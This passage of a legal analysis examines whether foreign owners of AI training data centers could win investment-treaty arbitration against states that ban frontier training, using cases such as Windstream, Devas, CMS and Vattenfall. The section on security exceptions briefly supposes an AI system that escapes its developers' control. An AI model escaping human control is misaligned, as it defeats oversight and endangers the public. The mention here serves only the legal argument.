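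An owner challenging a general training ban would have little evidence of this kind, because the law would apply to every operator above the threshold and officials would presumably talk about the dangers of AI rather than one foreign company. The Coupang investors would also have trouble proving expropriation. *Coupang's Korean dominance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the shares fell 50.7% after the data breach became public, but attributes only part of the fall to the breach and the regulators. The notice itself refers to "attempted expropriation".

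Even without targeting, an investor could argue that the training threshold was arbitrary, because the computation used in training is only a rough guide to a model's danger. Uruguay faced a comparable argument over its single-variant rule, which banned additional variants whether or not they misled anyone. One arbitrator, Gary Born, dissented because he thought this made the rule arbitrary, but the majority gave the government more room for judgment and found the rule reasonable. Most tribunals would probably take the majority's view of a compute threshold, particularly if the government had explained why it chose the number.

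### Did the state promise that training would stay legal?

Under broad clauses, the argument would often depend on the investor's legitimate expectations. Spain's solar cases have produced the most awards on this question. In 2007 Spain offered renewable energy producers a generous fixed price for their electricity. After the financial crisis it reduced the payments, and by 2014 it had replaced them with a system designed to give a standard plant a "reasonable return". Investors sued under the Energy Charter Treaty, and a number of tribunals found that Spain had frustrated their legitimate expectations, as WilmerHale notes.

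They did not agree on what creates such an expectation:

- In Charanne (2016), the majority held that the 2007 rules were general legislation and did not promise that the payments would never change. That case concerned only the milder cuts of 2010.
- In Eiser (2017), the tribunal accepted that Spain could change its rules, but held that it could not suddenly replace the whole system and destroy nearly all the value of existing plants. It awarded €128 million. A committee later annulled the award because an arbitrator had not disclosed his links to the investors' damages expert.
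- In Masdar (2018), the tribunal awarded €64.5 million to an Emirati-owned company. It relied partly on letters in which the government had confirmed the payment terms for that company's own plants.
- In Stadtwerke München (2019), the majority rejected the claim, partly because Spanish court rulings should have warned a careful investor that the payments could change.

Under *Charanne*, an investor could not complain about a training ban merely because training was legal when it built the site. *Eiser* is more useful to the investor, but only if the ban destroys nearly all of the site's value. Unlike a state that has merely never prohibited frontier training, Spain had offered a fixed price to attract investment, and investors built plants that needed that price to be profitable.

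The investor would therefore look for a more specific promise. A building permit is a poor candidate, because it confirms that the site complies with planning rules and usually has nothing to do with what the tenant computes there. If the state withdrew a ten-year property tax exemption after the site opened, the owner might have a good claim for the lost tax relief, but the exemption does not guarantee that the site will profit from training.

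In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for large data centers, and its definition of an eligible project expressly includes sites for AI training. An investor could argue that the US government had invited it to build the kind of site that the ban made useless. But the order applies to everyone and contains the usual clause stating that it creates no enforceable rights. The tribunal in Continental Casualty v. Argentina (2008) gave political statements less weight than any other kind of assurance, including contractual promises.

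An approval can matter more if the state knows that the project conflicts with its policy. In MTD v. Chile (2004), Chile's foreign investment commission approved a Malaysian company's plan to build a new town on land that was not zoned for it. The tribunal found a breach of fair and equitable treatment, but halved the damages because the company had not checked the rules properly. A comparable case could arise if one ministry approved a foreign-owned training campus while another was finalizing a ban.

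The best evidence would be a license to do frontier training at a named site for a fixed period, or a contract in which the government agreed to compensate the owner if the rules changed. Few owners are likely to have such a commitment, but one could also defeat the police-powers defense because of the exception in *Methanex*.

### Could investors have seen a ban coming?

Tribunals judge an investor's expectations as of the time it invested. *Methanex* and *Philip Morris* suggest that companies in controversial industries should expect stricter rules. The *Methanex* tribunal observed that regulators in the United States were well known for restricting harmful chemicals. In its 2016 ICSID award in the case against Uruguay, the *Philip Morris* tribunal wrote that cigarette companies could only have expected regulation to become progressively tighter.

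AI investors have had warnings too. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a threshold ten times the ceiling in the 2025 draft agreement. An investor that bought a training campus in 2026 could hardly claim to be surprised that governments regulated training at all.

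The investor could still argue that it expected safety tests and reports rather than a ban. Governments were competing to attract data centers, and President Trump revoked an earlier order that had required developers to report their largest training runs. A tribunal would probably find that a complete ban was possible but not likely at that time. That finding would help the investor under a broad clause, but it would not replace a promise from the state, because a state does not breach a treaty merely by doing something unexpected.

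The tribunal asks what risks a careful investor would have accepted when it bought the site. Warnings of a ban can therefore count against the investor here, including warnings too vague to make a restructuring an abuse of process. Even researchers' calls for a ban could weaken an investor's claim that it relied on the law staying the same.

### Two projects that governments stopped

A lawful ban can still lead to a breach if the government handles its consequences badly. In 2010 Windstream, an American company, signed a 20-year contract to sell Ontario's power authority electricity from a planned wind farm in Lake Ontario. The following year the province imposed a moratorium on offshore wind, saying it needed more scientific research. Windstream could not build, but the contract stayed in force. Five years later Ontario had done little of the research and had neither revived the project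 nor agreed on terms for ending it.

Windstream sued Canada under NAFTA over Ontario's moratorium on offshore wind. In 2016 the tribunal held that Canada had breached the treaty because Ontario left the company in legal and contractual limbo. The moratorium itself was not a breach, because Ontario had genuine scientific concerns. The tribunal awarded C$25.2 million, far less than the several hundred million that Windstream sought. It rejected the expropriation claim because the contract still formally existed and Windstream could still recover a C$6 million security deposit.

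NAFTA's governments had tied fair treatment to the customary minimum standard, so *Windstream* shows that an investor can win under this narrower wording even when the ban itself is lawful. The case would be particularly relevant to a temporary training ban. Suppose a government hired a foreign-owned company to build a computing cluster for its national laboratories, then paused frontier training "until safety research is complete". If the pause lasted for years and the government neither released the company from its contract nor renegotiated it, the company could make much the same claim.

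Bear Creek, a Canadian company, planned a silver mine in southern Peru, near the Bolivian border. Foreigners needed special permission to hold mining rights there, and Peru gave Bear Creek that permission in 2007. In 2011, after large and sometimes violent protests against mining, the government revoked it. In 2017 a tribunal found an indirect expropriation, although the treaty contained wording similar to the American "rare circumstances" clause. Peru had revoked one company's permission without giving it a chance to respond, and the tribunal did not accept that the unrest justified this. It awarded $18.2 million, roughly what the company had spent. Bear Creek had asked for more than $500 million. One arbitrator, Philippe Sands, would have halved the award because he thought the company had contributed to the unrest by failing to win local support.

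WilmerHale infers from *Bear Creek* that withdrawing a project's rights because of local opposition may be expropriation if the state could have used less intrusive measures, and notes that Chile has already partly revoked a data center's permits over environmental concerns. But *Bear Creek* concerned a permission that the state gave one investor and then withdrew. A government would be in a much better position than Peru if it passed a nationwide training ban, but in a similar one if it revoked a single foreign campus's training license in response to protests.

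### What if the ban exempts someone?

Most treaties require the host state to treat foreign investors no less favorably than domestic investors in "like circumstances". The foreign investor must identify a comparable domestic investor and show that the state treated that investor better. The state can then try to justify the difference.

The choice of comparator often decides a discrimination claim. Methanex compared itself with American producers of ethanol, a rival additive that California had not banned. The tribunal instead compared it with American methanol producers, which the ban had hurt in the same way, and so found no discrimination.

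A measure that applies to everyone can still discriminate against foreign investors. S.D. Myers, an American company, wanted to dispose of Canadian hazardous waste in Ohio, but Canada banned exports of the waste in 1995. The ban covered exporters of any nationality, but a tribunal found in 2000 that Canada had adopted it largely to protect Canadian disposal companies, and later awarded S.D. Myers C$6.05 million. An investor does not always need to prove a protectionist motive. According to Wolters Kluwer, the United States rejected a proposal to limit national treatment in its model treaty to measures with a mainly discriminatory purpose.

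If a training ban exempted American laboratories but not foreign ones, a foreign laboratory with a covered investment in the United States would have a strong claim. The government would have to explain why a model was dangerous when a foreign laboratory trained it but acceptable when an American one did. It might cite the risk of espionage, but that argument would be difficult to make if it had already approved the foreign laboratory's investment. An exemption for "existing licensed developers" could have the same effect if all of them were American.

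The owner of a data center would have more difficulty making a claim than the laboratory. If the exemption depended on who trained the model, each owner's business would depend on its tenant. A Korean-owned site could keep its business by leasing to an exempt laboratory, and an American-owned site with a foreign tenant could lose its business. The Korean owner would have a better claim if the exemption depended on who owned the site, or if officials approved training only at American-owned campuses.

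An exemption for a joint international project would be easier to defend. A public project that trains models under international supervision is not in like circumstances with a commercial data center, and domestic companies would also lose the right to train. But if the state closed foreign-owned sites and moved their work to a domestic company's campus, the foreign owners could argue that the ban had transferred their business to a competitor. Quinn Emanuel distinguishes general, proportionate security measures from those that favor a domestic champion or force a transfer of value. The United States could answer that its treaties usually exclude government procurement from the national treatment rule. That exclusion might cover its choice of a supplier for the project, but probably not its decision to close the other sites.

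A ban could also discriminate among foreign investors. Suppose the United States let companies from countries that had joined an international agreement train at approved sites, and excluded everyone else. A Bahraini investor could invoke most-favored-nation treatment, the promise that it will be treated as well as investors from any third country. The United States would reply that companies from member countries face inspections at home and are therefore not in like circumstances. That reply would be much less convincing if the Bahraini company had offered to accept the same inspections.

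## Can the state rely on security, necessity or the agreement behind the ban?

If the investment treaty has a security clause that lets the state judge for itself what its security requires, that clause would usually be the state's best defense. American trade agreements with South Korea and Singapore have such clauses, which could defeat even a claim over seized chips. Any state can plead necessity under customary law, but the plea would probably fail, because the state would have to prove that a ban was the only way to avert an imminent danger. An international agreement to ban training would help the state more against investors from countries that had joined it than against other investors.

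A state needs these defenses only if it would otherwise be in breach, for instance because the police-powers doctrine does not cover its actions. No tribunal has applied any of them to AI, so what follows about a training ban is inference.

### Who decides what security requires?

The 2012 US model treaty lets a state take measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Under this kind of clause, which lawyers call self-judging, the state does not have to prove that it needed the measure, although most commentators think it must still invoke the clause in good faith. Other treaties say "necessary" without "it considers", so a tribunal decides for itself whether the measure was necessary. In a 2016 award against India, quoted in the international trade law blog post *Investment Arbitrators Weigh In on GATT Article XXI* (2018), the tribunal held that a security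 clause is self-judging only if specific wording gives the state full discretion.

| Treaty | Security clause | Who judges the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| US–South Korea trade agreement | Self-judging, with a footnote that binds the tribunal | The state |
| US–Singapore trade agreement; CPTPP | Self-judging | The state, probably subject to good faith |
| Energy Charter Treaty, 1994 text | Self-judging, but not for expropriation | The state on fair treatment; the clause does not cover expropriation |
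| US–Argentina BIT; India–Germany BIT | "Necessary" | The tribunal |
| China–Netherlands BIT | None | The state must rely on customary law |

The footnote in the Korean agreement is unusually strong because, if a state invokes the security exception in an investor's arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". The US–Colombia agreement has the same footnote, and in Seda v. Colombia (2024) a tribunal applied it to dismiss claims by American investors over a property development that Colombia had seized. A Korean fund with a campus in Texas could therefore prove expropriation and still lose if the United States invoked the exception.

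A Bahraini fund might do better, depending on how the security clause in its treaty is worded. The United States began adding self-judging language, which lets a state decide for itself what its security requires, to its investment treaties in the late 1990s, around the time it signed the one with Bahrain. Its older treaties with eastern European countries generally lack this language.

The wording would also matter if Japan sued on SoftBank's behalf under the 1953 friendship treaty. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) reviewed American security measures under a similar treaty because the treaty's security clause used only the word "necessary". Japan's treaty uses much the same language, so the United States could not end Japan's case just by invoking security.

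### One canceled contract, two results

Two tribunals disagreed about the same security decision by India. In January 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease satellite spectrum to Devas, an Indian company, for internet and multimedia services. In February 2011 India's Cabinet Committee on Security decided that the state needed the spectrum itself, and Antrix ended the contract. The government cited the needs of the armed and paramilitary forces, but also those of the railways, public utilities and society in general.

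Three Mauritian shareholders in Devas sued under India's treaty with Mauritius, which has a clause protecting any action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests". IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018) explains that the tribunal did not regard this clause as self-judging, but also did not require India to show that no other measure was available. The majority attributed 60% of the spectrum to military and paramilitary needs, which the clause covered, and treated taking the rest as an expropriation. A government statement published in LiveLaw's *Government's Response to Antrix-Devas Verdict* put India's liability at 40% of the investment's value. In 2020 the tribunal set the sum at about $111 million plus interest.

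Deutsche Telekom, which held its Devas shares through a Singaporean subsidiary, sued under India's treaty with Germany, which allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. In its *Interim Award* (2017), published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the tribunal rejected the defense entirely. It accepted that military communications are a security interest, but found that India had mixed military and civilian aims and had not shown that the military ones required annulling the whole contract. IISD's *India found in breach of BIT with Germany by UNCITRAL tribunal* reports that the tribunal found a breach of fair and equitable treatment. The tribunal later awarded about $93 million plus interest.

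Part of the disagreement comes from the treaties' wording, because an action can be directed at security without being necessary for it. If a government closed a foreign-owned data center campus, costing the owner $5 billion, and gave 60% of the campus's electricity to military computing and 40% to households, it might owe $2 billion under the Mauritian approach. Under the German approach, it would owe the full $5 billion unless it could prove that the armed forces needed the closure.

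A government that wanted to rely on security would be wise not to mix a training ban with other policies. If ministers also praised the ban for lowering electricity prices or helping domestic chip buyers, investors would quote them as evidence that it had other purposes.

### Huawei and Nexperia

The next important award on technology and security will probably come from Huawei's claim against Sweden. In 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator required bidders for 5G frequencies to exclude Huawei's equipment and to remove any already in their older networks by 2025. Huawei challenged the decision in the Swedish courts and lost at every level. In January 2022 it also filed a claim at ICSID under the 1982 treaty between China and Sweden. UNCTAD's *Sweden* records a claim of 5.2 billion kronor (about $570 million) for discrimination, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation.

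The tribunal heard the case in London from November 25 to December 5, 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) gave the parties until June 2025 for their last submissions. The case was still under way in 2026, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Can Sweden’s new public procurement legislation mitigate China risk* (2026) and White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*. Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, who presided over the Deutsche Telekom case, also presides over this one. Her role in both is weak evidence about the result because the treaties differ, but the parties will have studied her earlier award closely. The European Commission applied to intervene in April 2024 to argue about how freely states may define their essential security, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024).

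A Danish case shows that a court can accept a security measure and still order payment. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*, reports that a Copenhagen court awarded damages to the network operator TDC NET, which had to remove Huawei equipment. The court held that the removal went beyond regulation. It applied Danish law rather than a treaty, and the claimant owned the equipment and was not the excluded supplier. A data center owner that had to remove its chips would be in a position similar to TDC NET's.

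The case of Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen that belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, more closely resembles a government takeover. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law, the Goods Availability Act, to gain the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. The ministry feared that production and know-how would move to China. In October, at the request of Nexperia executives, an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief as a director and put nearly all the votes attached to Wingtech's shares under independent control.

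The minister suspended the order on November 19, 2025, but did not revoke it, according to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). Wingtech has given notice under the treaty between China and the Netherlands. IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company announced that it intended to seek about $8 billion in arbitration. It is unclear from public reports whether it has since filed a formal claim. Lawyers quoted in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* thought full compensation unlikely.

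The two companies are also suing each other. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) from Nexperia in a Chinese court. Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw the Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million if it violates the court's measures (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026).

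Causation is difficult to show because Wingtech lost control mainly through the court, and it would be hard to hold the Netherlands liable for an ordinary judgment. A state that put a data center under public management by ministerial order alone could not make that argument.

The China–Netherlands treaty contains no security clause, so if a tribunal found a breach, the Dutch government would have to plead necessity. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* points out that the ministry weakened that plea by saying it wanted to prevent shortages "in an emergency", which implies that the emergency had not yet happened.

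### Can AI itself be the threat?

The Huawei and Nexperia cases both involve suspicion of a foreign owner. So do most of the AI risks that White & Case lists as things that might lead states to act, such as foreign governments that can demand data from their companies, or models that reflect the politics of the country that trained them. Under a training ban, the danger would be the model itself, and the same rules would apply whatever the owner's nationality.

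The American clauses do not limit essential security to threats from hostile states. A World Trade Organization panel in Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) described essential security interests as those relating to a state's basic functions, such as protecting its territory and population from external threats and keeping law and order at home. An AI system that helped terrorists make a pathogen or attack the power grid would fit that description fairly easily. A system that escaped its developers' control is a less familiar kind of threat because it need not involve an enemy. But tribunals in the Argentine cases accepted that an economic collapse, which also has no enemy behind it, can threaten essential security.

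The ban's general scope makes a hidden protectionist motive less likely, which helps the state show good faith. But it also makes the ban look more like ordinary safety regulation, and investors would argue that a state cannot turn every safety rule into a security measure. Lightfoot and colleagues expect tribunals to focus on proportionality, legitimate expectations and good faith when states regulate technology in the public interest, including for national security.

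If a tribunal can review the state's use of a security clause, it would look most closely at the ban's computation threshold. The threshold in the 2025 draft agreement is about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, but people could continue to use GPT-4 and much stronger models. The tribunal might ask why a small new model would threaten national security if a larger old one does not. The government could answer that better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a low threshold leaves a margin for progress. That argument is reasonable, but the government would need to have made it, with some evidence, when it adopted the ban.

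Under a self-judging clause, the same answer would almost certainly be enough. The state's own conduct would be the main threat to its defense. If it declared frontier training an intolerable risk and then let a favored domestic laboratory continue it commercially, an investor could argue that the government did not believe its stated reason for the ban.

### What a plea of necessity requires

A state without a usable security clause can invoke necessity, a defense in customary international law. Tribunals usually take the conditions from Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001. The state must show that:

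- its act was the "only way" to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- the act did not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community;
- the obligation it broke does not exclude the defense; and
- the state did not contribute to the situation.

A state that fails any of these loses the defense. Under the Commission's commentary, an act is not the "only way" if other lawful means are available, even if they cost more or are less convenient.

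The ICJ applied the imminence condition to a precautionary measure in Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros (1997). Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, then stopped work because it feared for Budapest's drinking water and the surrounding environment. The Court accepted that these were essential interests and said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. But it found Hungary's fears too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

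This would be a serious obstacle for a training ban. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, and few who support a ban would call it certain. The Commission's commentary does allow some scientific uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A ban that followed an actual disaster, or a near miss that investigators had traced to a frontier model, would be much easier to defend than one based on forecasts.

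### Argentina's crisis

The best-known investment cases on necessity arose from Argentina's economic collapse. When Argentina privatized its gas industry in the 1990s, it let companies calculate their tariffs in dollars and adjust them for US inflation. By late 2001 the economy was failing, people were rioting and presidents were resigning within days of taking office. In January 2002 the government converted the tariffs into pesos at one peso to the dollar and froze them. The peso soon lost most of its dollar value, and so did the companies' revenue.

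Several American shareholders sued under the same US–Argentina treaty, including CMS, which owned part of a gas pipeline company, and LG&E, which owned shares in gas distributors. The tribunals in both cases found that Argentina had broken its promises to investors, including fair and equitable treatment, but neither found an expropriation. They disagreed about whether the crisis excused Argentina's breaches.

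| | CMS (2005) | LG&E (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| How severe was the crisis? | Severe, but not a total collapse | Severe enough to threaten the state's survival |
| Were there alternatives? | Yes, economists disagreed about them | A broad recovery package was the only response |
| Had Argentina contributed? | Yes, substantially | The investors had not proved it |
| Result | No excuse; $133.2 million | Excused for about 17 months; $57.4 million for other periods |

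Argentina asked an ICSID committee to annul the CMS award. In 2007 the committee criticized the tribunal for treating the treaty's security clause and customary necessity as the same defense. The committee explained that a state has not breached the relevant promises if the security clause applies, whereas necessity only excuses a breach. The committee thought the tribunal had made a serious legal error, but it had no power to correct such errors, so CMS kept its damages.

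LG&E is the more encouraging award for a government, but relying on it would be risky. The tribunal applied the treaty's security clause and used Article 25 mainly as support, so the decision is less useful under a treaty with no such clause. It also found that Argentina had needed *some* emergency package, without asking closely whether it had needed to freeze gas tariffs. A ban on frontier training might pass if a tribunal asked only whether governments had to do something about frontier AI, but investors would have plenty of alternatives to suggest if it asked whether the ban itself was necessary.

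A state could, for example, have licensed large training runs, required safety tests before each one, or put inspectors in the data centers. It could have banned only runs larger than today's largest, or paused them for a year. The state would have to show why these alternatives would not have worked. Its best argument is that nobody can reliably test a model for dangerous abilities before training it, and that a model can cause harm or be stolen before its developer has finished testing. An investor would reply that the state allows inference under inspection and evidently trusts its inspectors to monitor it.

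A ban by one country alone would not remove the danger if laboratories could move their training runs abroad, and the state could then hardly call the ban the only way to remove it. A ban that covered nearly every country with large data centers would be easier to defend as effective.

Many governments have also contributed to the situation by subsidizing AI companies, competing for data centers and speeding up permits for them. The CMS tribunal counted Argentina's own economic policies against it, and an American investor would surely cite the 2025 executive order that promised faster permits for AI training sites.

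### Why compensation may still be owed

A state that successfully pleads necessity might still have to compensate investors. Article 27 of the Commission's articles leaves the question open, and tribunals have disagreed. The CMS tribunal thought Argentina would have had to pay even if its plea had succeeded, while the LG&E tribunal made the investors bear their losses for the period of the emergency.

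Article 27 also provides that the obligation applies again once the danger has passed. In LG&E, the 17-month period of necessity ended when Argentina had a new elected president and a calmer economy. A permanent training ban would be harder to excuse on this ground, because the state would have to keep showing that the danger was grave and that the ban was still the only way to address it.

Necessity is even harder to prove for expropriation, because the breach is the failure to pay. A government that seized $4 billion of chips without compensating the owner would have to show that refusing to pay was the only way to avert the peril. A poor country in a financial crisis might be able to show that, but the United States, Germany and Japan could not plausibly claim that they had to choose between controlling AI and paying for the chips.

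### When does a later agreement prevail?

A state that adopted the ban because an international agreement required it might argue that the agreement overrides the older investment treaty. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers successive treaties on the same subject. If both states belong to both treaties, the earlier treaty applies only where it is compatible with the later one. If one of them never joined the later treaty, the earlier treaty governs their relations. The United States has signed but not ratified the Convention, though it accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law.

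Even between two members of the AI agreement, the argument has two weaknesses. First, the agreement and an investment treaty may not have the same subject. Many tribunals gave a similar reason for rejecting EU states' argument that EU law had displaced their older investment treaties. Second, the AI agreement and the investment treaty may be compatible, because a state can both ban training and compensate investors. They would conflict if the agreement prohibited compensation or expressly overrode investors' rights.

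A treaty cannot impose duties on a state outside it without that state's consent. If the United States and China agreed to ban training and South Korea stayed out, the agreement could not reduce what the United States owed to Korean investors. The United States could still invoke the security clause in its trade agreement with South Korea, since South Korea accepted that defense.

An agreement can also influence how a tribunal interprets an investment treaty. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of other international rules that apply between the parties. For instance, a tribunal deciding whether a ban was arbitrary could consider that both governments had agreed that frontier training was dangerous.

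Tribunals consider such agreements as evidence even where they are not binding between the two states. In Chemtura, a dispute over Canada's restrictions on the pesticide lindane, the tribunal took growing international concern about lindane, including agreements to limit persistent pollutants, as a sign that Canada had acted in good faith.

Other tribunals have limited how far a state can rely on such an agreement. In S.D. Myers, Canada defended its export ban partly by citing a treaty on hazardous waste. The tribunal reasoned that a state with several equally effective ways to meet its environmental obligations should choose the one most consistent with its investment obligations. If an AI agreement let members choose between closing sites and inspecting them, a state that closed them could not use the agreement to justify that choice. In Santa Elena, the tribunal held that the international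 source of Costa Rica's obligation to protect the environment did not change its duty to pay for the estate.

### A Security Council decision

The UN Security Council can bind countries that never signed an AI agreement. Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty. If the Council ordered all states to stop frontier training, an investor could not successfully argue that an investment treaty required the host state to allow it. Any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto such a decision, so it is only realistic if both support the ban.

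Article 103 applies only where obligations conflict. If a resolution ordered states to stop training but did not mention compensation, a state could obey it and still compensate investors. The Council has expressly addressed claims before. After the Gulf War, Resolution 687 (1991) required states to ensure that Iraq could not bring claims over contracts disrupted by the sanctions. Investors would argue that the Council could have barred their claims in the same way but did not.

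The resolution would help in another way under American treaties. Their essential security clause also covers measures a state considers necessary to fulfill its obligations to maintain or restore international peace and security. The United States could rely on that part of the clause without showing that AI threatened its own security.

### Two versions of the same claim

Suppose an Emirati fund owns a British data center worth $10 billion. Britain joins an international agreement that requires members to close large training sites, and closes this one. The site's value falls to $2 billion. The fund claims the $8 billion loss under Britain's 1992 treaty with the UAE, which contains no security clause that Britain could rely on.

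If the UAE has also joined, Britain can argue that the newer agreement prevails, and it is probably right about the duty to close the site. The fund would also struggle to call the closure arbitrary, particularly if the Emirati government owns the fund. But the agreement does not forbid Britain to pay, so the tribunal could still award compensation if it decided that the closure was an expropriation and not ordinary regulation.

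If the UAE had not joined the agreement, only the investment treaty would apply between the two states, so Britain could not use the agreement as a legal excuse. Britain could still use it as evidence, as Canada did in Chemtura, that dozens of governments had reached the same view of the danger. The fund could argue more strongly that Britain should have allowed inference or found another solution, and that Britain had chosen to sign an agreement it knew would conflict with its promises to Emirati investors.

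If the Security Council had then ordered all states to close such sites, the UAE's refusal to join would matter much less, because the order would bind both governments. The fund could no longer object to the closure itself, and the main question would be whether Britain owed it compensation.

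## What did Vattenfall obtain from Germany, and why?

Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned energy company, brought two claims against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT) and settled both. It gave up the first in return for a looser environmental permit for a coal plant. The second, over the closure of its nuclear plants, ended in 2021 after Germany agreed to pay €1,425 million. No tribunal decided whether Germany had breached the treaty. German constitutional law explains the nuclear payment better than the treaty does, although the treaty claim may have affected the payment's timing and size.

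### The Moorburg coal plant

In September 2008 Hamburg gave Vattenfall a permit to use water from the Elbe for a new coal-fired power station at Moorburg, with conditions to protect the river. According to IISD's *Background paper on Vattenfall v. Germany arbitration*, Hamburg considered these conditions necessary under EU water law. Vattenfall objected to them and took Germany to ICSID in 2009. Transnational Institute's *Background to the new dispute Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* (2013) describes this as the first known investor-state case against Germany.

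The two sides signed a settlement in August 2010, and the tribunal recorded it as an award on March 11, 2011. Under the text ICSID certified, Vattenfall would receive a modified water permit, effective immediately, and Hamburg would release it from promises to lay district heating pipelines and build a cooler for the plant's discharge. Neither side admitted liability, each paid its own lawyers, and the agreement provides for no compensation.

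The plant started operating in 2014. According to *Vattenfall vs. Germany I*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Germany had broken EU environmental law by authorizing the plant without ensuring that its water use would not harm protected fish. A government could face a similar conflict if a data center owner offered to drop its claim in return for an exemption from a training ban. The exemption would cost no money, but it might breach the international agreement behind the ban.

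### From extension to closure

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power in 2002, when it passed a law giving each plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce. Operators could transfer these rights to newer plants. The law set no closing dates, but a plant had to close once it had used up its rights.

In late 2010 a new government granted the plants additional production rights, extending their lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, parliament reversed the policy that summer. The new law took effect on August 6. It canceled the additional rights and, for the first time, set a closing date for every plant. Nuclear Engineering International reports that eight of the 17 working plants closed immediately and that the rest had to close by the end of 2022.

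Vattenfall immediately lost two plants, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, which it owned jointly with the German utility E.ON. It also had a minority stake in a third, Brokdorf, which could keep running for several more years.

In May 2012 Vattenfall filed a claim at ICSID under the ECT. It alleged expropriation, unfair treatment, discrimination and other breaches, and also challenged a German tax on nuclear fuel. Meanwhile Vattenfall, E.ON and a third utility, RWE, asked Germany's Constitutional Court to strike down the 2011 law. E.ON and RWE are German, so they had no treaty claim against their own government.

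### What the Constitutional Court decided

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law in December 2016. According to its official summary of the judgment, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), closing the plants was not expropriation because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired them. Investment treaties do not require anyone to acquire the property for indirect expropriation to occur, so this part of the ruling did not settle Vattenfall's claim at ICSID.

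The judges also held that parliament could react to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger. With a high-risk technology, parliament could consider a change in the public's view of the risk. The judges held that it could also cancel the 2010 extension without paying for the lost production, because the companies had done nothing to earn the additional rights, which came from a political decision, and had held those rights too briefly to adapt their businesses to them.

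But the court found two losses for which parliament should have provided compensation or some other remedy. One concerned production rights that parliament had granted in 2002 to make up for limiting the plants' lives, which gave the companies a strong reason to rely on them. Because of the new closing dates, Vattenfall and RWE could not use up these rights in their own plants, while their competitors could. The court saw no good reason for the unequal treatment, and pointed out that parliament could have avoided it by staggering the closing dates differently, without delaying the end of nuclear power.

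The other loss was money that companies, relying on the extension, had spent on their plants between October 28, 2010 and March 16, 2011. The court held that the companies did not have to expect parliament to abandon such a basic decision before the next election.

The court gave parliament until June 30, 2018, to correct the law, and parliament passed an amendment that year. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *A Battle on Two Fronts* (2021) explains that Vattenfall could claim compensation only if it had first tried in good faith to sell its unused rights at a reasonable price. The amendment also limited compensation to two-thirds of the unused electricity at Brunsbüttel and half at Krümmel, which matched Vattenfall's shares in the two plants.

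Vattenfall complained to the court again and won. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the amendment had never taken effect because it depended on a decision by the European Commission, and the government had not obtained a binding one. The judges also found that the amendment would not have solved the problem. As Vattenfall (2021) emphasized in a submission on the next bill, the judges considered it unreasonable to make the company offer its rights to E.ON, its only possible buyer.

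### Nine years without an award

Meanwhile, the arbitration continued, and the tribunal held its main hearing in Washington in October 2016. In August 2018 it rejected Germany's argument that the *Achmea* judgment barred the case. Germany then tried twice to have all three arbitrators removed, but ICSID rejected both attempts. In the first, Germany alleged, among other things, that the arbitrators' questions favored Vattenfall, according to Deutscher Bundestag (2020), a government answer to members of the German parliament.

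According to ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021), the arbitrators proposed in April 2019 to decide jurisdiction and liability first and leave damages for later. Vattenfall agreed, but Germany strongly objected, and the arbitrators dropped the idea a few weeks later. They held a week-long hearing on damages in November 2020. The hearing is only weak evidence that they were leaning toward Vattenfall, because they had not decided liability or Germany's other objections to jurisdiction.

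The government announced a deal with the four nuclear operators on March 5, 2021, about a month before the last main submissions in the arbitration were due. The parties suspended the case six days later, and the tribunal closed it on November 9, 2021, after the settlement took effect. Each side paid its own costs and half of the tribunal's. BMU (2021), a report by Germany's environment ministry, put the government's costs at €25.5 million by late April, including €10.7 million for lawyers and €8.8 million for forensic accountants.

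### What each company received

The table shows the payments in millions of euros, from BMU's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, the government's summary of the terms.

| Company | Unusable production rights | Investments that lost their value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 |
| RWE | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
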